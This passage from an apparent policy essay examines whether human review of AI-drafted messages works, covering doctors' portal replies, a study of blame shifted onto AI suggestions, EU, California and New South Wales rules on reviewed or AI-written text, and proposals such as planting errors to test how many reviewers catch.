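Other field data are no more encouraging about whether AI drafts save time. A Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with what doctors had written in more than 146,000 portal conversations. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context, and Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* adds that they were too long and skipped follow-up questions. The comparison seems to estimate how much editing the drafts would need rather than measure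 how long editing took, and a doctor may be happy to send a draft that differs from what she would have written. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that in practice clinics seldom used such drafts, nearly always had to edit them and didn't consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

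Doctors may be more careful with their own patients, or they may just find it easier to ignore a draft when nobody has asked them to review it. These figures count drafts used and words changed, not errors that reached patients. A doctor who uses only the drafts that look right may still use one with an error she can't see.

### Who gets the blame

When a reviewed message is wrong, people have to decide whom to blame. In 2016 Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they only partly controlled. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, the operators took nearly all the blame, although the control panel had given them a poor picture of the plant's condition.

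Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found signs that people can blame an AI instead. They recruited 113 students to chat by phone with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. After five minutes of small talk, the pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner followed a script and either agreed with the student's choices or blocked any agreement. Half of the students used WhatsApp, and half used Google Allo, an app whose AI suggested replies they could tap to send. The students then divided 100 percent of the responsibility for the outcome.

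| Average in the 48 failed conversations | WhatsApp | Allo, with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility given to the partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| Responsibility students gave themselves | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| Trust in the partner | 1.92 | 3.04 |

That leaves about 16 percent for the AI, although a few students account for much of it, and the average is 7.5 percent when extreme answers are excluded. When the conversation succeeded, the students gave the AI almost no credit. They blamed the partner less partly because of the AI, even though he had never used a suggested reply.

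The design probably exaggerates the shift, because only the students who used Allo could assign blame to an AI, and people may assign some blame to a third option just because it is offered. The difference in trust is better evidence, since both groups answered the same question about the partner, but each group had only 24 students and the two apps differed in other ways. Later experiments give the idea only weak support. When Khadpe and colleagues labelled an unkind message from John as partly AI-written, participants' opinion of him hardly changed.

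For officials who sign AI drafts, Elish's original version may be the greater danger. Suppose a county cuts its alert desk from three officers to one, and the remaining officer approves a draft that directs drivers over a flooded bridge. The county can blame her because she signed it, and the managers who set her workload may face no questions. Punishing the signer also doesn't explain what went wrong, as the Vanderbilt case showed.

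### Laws that depend on review

The European Union's AI Act puts something very close to the accountability view into law. Since 2 August 2026, it has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text to disclose that AI generated it, if the text is meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The European Commission has adopted guidance on these duties, according to its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

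In that guidance, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject. They must at least check the facts. Grammar corrections, automated reviews and quick approvals by an editor don't count. If an AI changes the substance after the sign-off, the exemption lapses. The public must also be able to easily find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

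A weather institute that posts an AI-written storm warning without review must label it, but a civil protection agency needs no label if a public official approved the warning first and the agency takes responsibility for it. This exemption gives agencies a reason to review warnings, because labels made the CDC's posts slightly less credible in Long and colleagues' experiment. It also gives them a reason to count a quick glance as a review, and readers can't tell from an unlabelled warning how carefully the official checked it.

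The duty under European law doesn't cover private letters, such as Pavel's apology, or communications within an organisation. An email like Vanderbilt's, sent by a college office to its own students, would therefore probably need no label in Europe even if nobody had reviewed it.

California enacted a similar exemption for medical messages in 2024. Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics that use AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, but it exempts messages that a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The exemption is consistent with the accountability view, but it depends on the review catching mistakes. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation read the drafts before sending them. If that counts as review, the reply about the stomach bug could go to a child's parents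 with no disclaimer and no instructions for reaching someone who might spot the mistake.

The state's later law on police reports, Senate Bill 524, requires more than human review. According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, which reproduces the enacted text, a report written even partly by AI must name the program and carry a notice. The officer must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

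EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the bill, explains that judges and defence lawyers can use the first draft to see which parts the officer wrote. A single report that matches its draft is little evidence that the officer failed to review it, since a correct draft needs no changes. But if an officer has signed 300 reports in a year without changing a word of any draft, a defence lawyer has reason to ask whether the officer read them. This law also reflects the accountability view, and it lets outsiders check whether officers review the reports they sign.

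### Words that have to be the signer's own

Courts in New South Wales, Australia, don't accept AI-written evidence even if a person has reviewed it. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's practice note for the state's Land and Environment Court, bars people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness says. Each document must state that AI wasn't used in these ways. Spelling correction and translation are allowed. The Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* contains the same ban, and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed both notes as current in May.

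These rules come closest to the authenticity view, although the courts are protecting knowledge rather than feeling. A witness who says the car was "going quite fast" tells the court something about how sure she is, and more polished wording would remove that information. The ban extends to other material tendered in evidence, so it might also cover letters of remorse like the Christchurch arsonist's. The same court takes the accountability view of lawyers' written arguments. A lawyer may draft them with AI but must verify that every case cited exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not leave that verification to another AI tool.

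England may end up with a similar division. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed in February 2026 that lawyers declare they hadn't used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. For other documents, the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility would be enough. Respondents largely agreed about the lawyers' own documents but were divided on witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). The council planned to publish its final report later in the year.

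Some universities reserve some messages for people to write because of what readers need. The University of Michigan's *Generative AI Guidelines*, written for its communications office, prioritize human responses in sensitive communications and rule out using AI to replace "the personal voice necessary in times of crisis or hardship". The University of Rochester's *Generative AI Policy/Guidelines Recommendations for Marketing, Communications, and Digital Teams* advise against using AI for content that needs "a very human and authentic level of engagement", such as crisis communications.

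Both reflect the authenticity view, which suits a letter to students after a death but suits other crisis messages less well. If a chemical leaks on campus, students need to know which building to avoid, and they won't care whether the warning sounds personal. Taken literally, Rochester's advice would stop the office from using AI to draft that warning. Authenticity isn't a good reason for such a rule, though there may be others, such as the risk that the draft names the wrong building.

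### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs the source facts before she reads the draft. The doctors in the simulation had each patient's message in front of them and still missed the signs of a blood clot, so having the facts nearby isn't enough. Review seems to work better when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, an overview of voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Someone who has just dictated a note knows what she said. The errors were also common enough to expect, and many probably looked like nonsense. The overview warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

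A duty officer could write down the area, the road and the shelter before she opens the AI's draft, then check the draft against her list instead of asking whether it sounds right. Researchers could test this by repeating the doctors' simulation and showing half of the doctors each patient's message a minute before the draft.

The evidence on review time is indirect. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Most portal replies are shorter than these notes, but an office that expects large savings from AI drafts is probably relying on its staff to check them only briefly. Medical Economics lists workload and burnout among the possible reasons the doctors missed errors, but nobody tested whether giving them more or less time made a difference.

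The European guidance describes editorial control as the authority to approve, alter or reject a text on grounds of substance. The New York staff ignored most of the drafts, so staff do use this authority when they have it, but the figures don't show that patients got fewer errors as a result. The authority to reject a draft also means little if the reviewer has nothing else to send. An officer who has only the AI's draft can't reject it without leaving households unwarned, so she needs a template as well.

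A record lets other people find out later what happened, though it doesn't make anyone read more carefully at the time. Legal Futures describes an English rape trial that a judge stopped because the complainant had used AI to rehearse answers for cross-examination. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, partly because the AI's questions and answers were on the complainant's phone and a jury could see them all. Witness coaching usually happens in private and leaves no such record.

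The record on reviewers should include more than their edits, since several doctors edited faulty drafts and left the errors in. An office could plant errors in some drafts and count how many its reviewers catch, using software to stop those drafts from going out. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 83 and 94 percent, provided real errors are no harder to spot. If they caught a third, as the doctors did, the office would know not to rely on their signatures.
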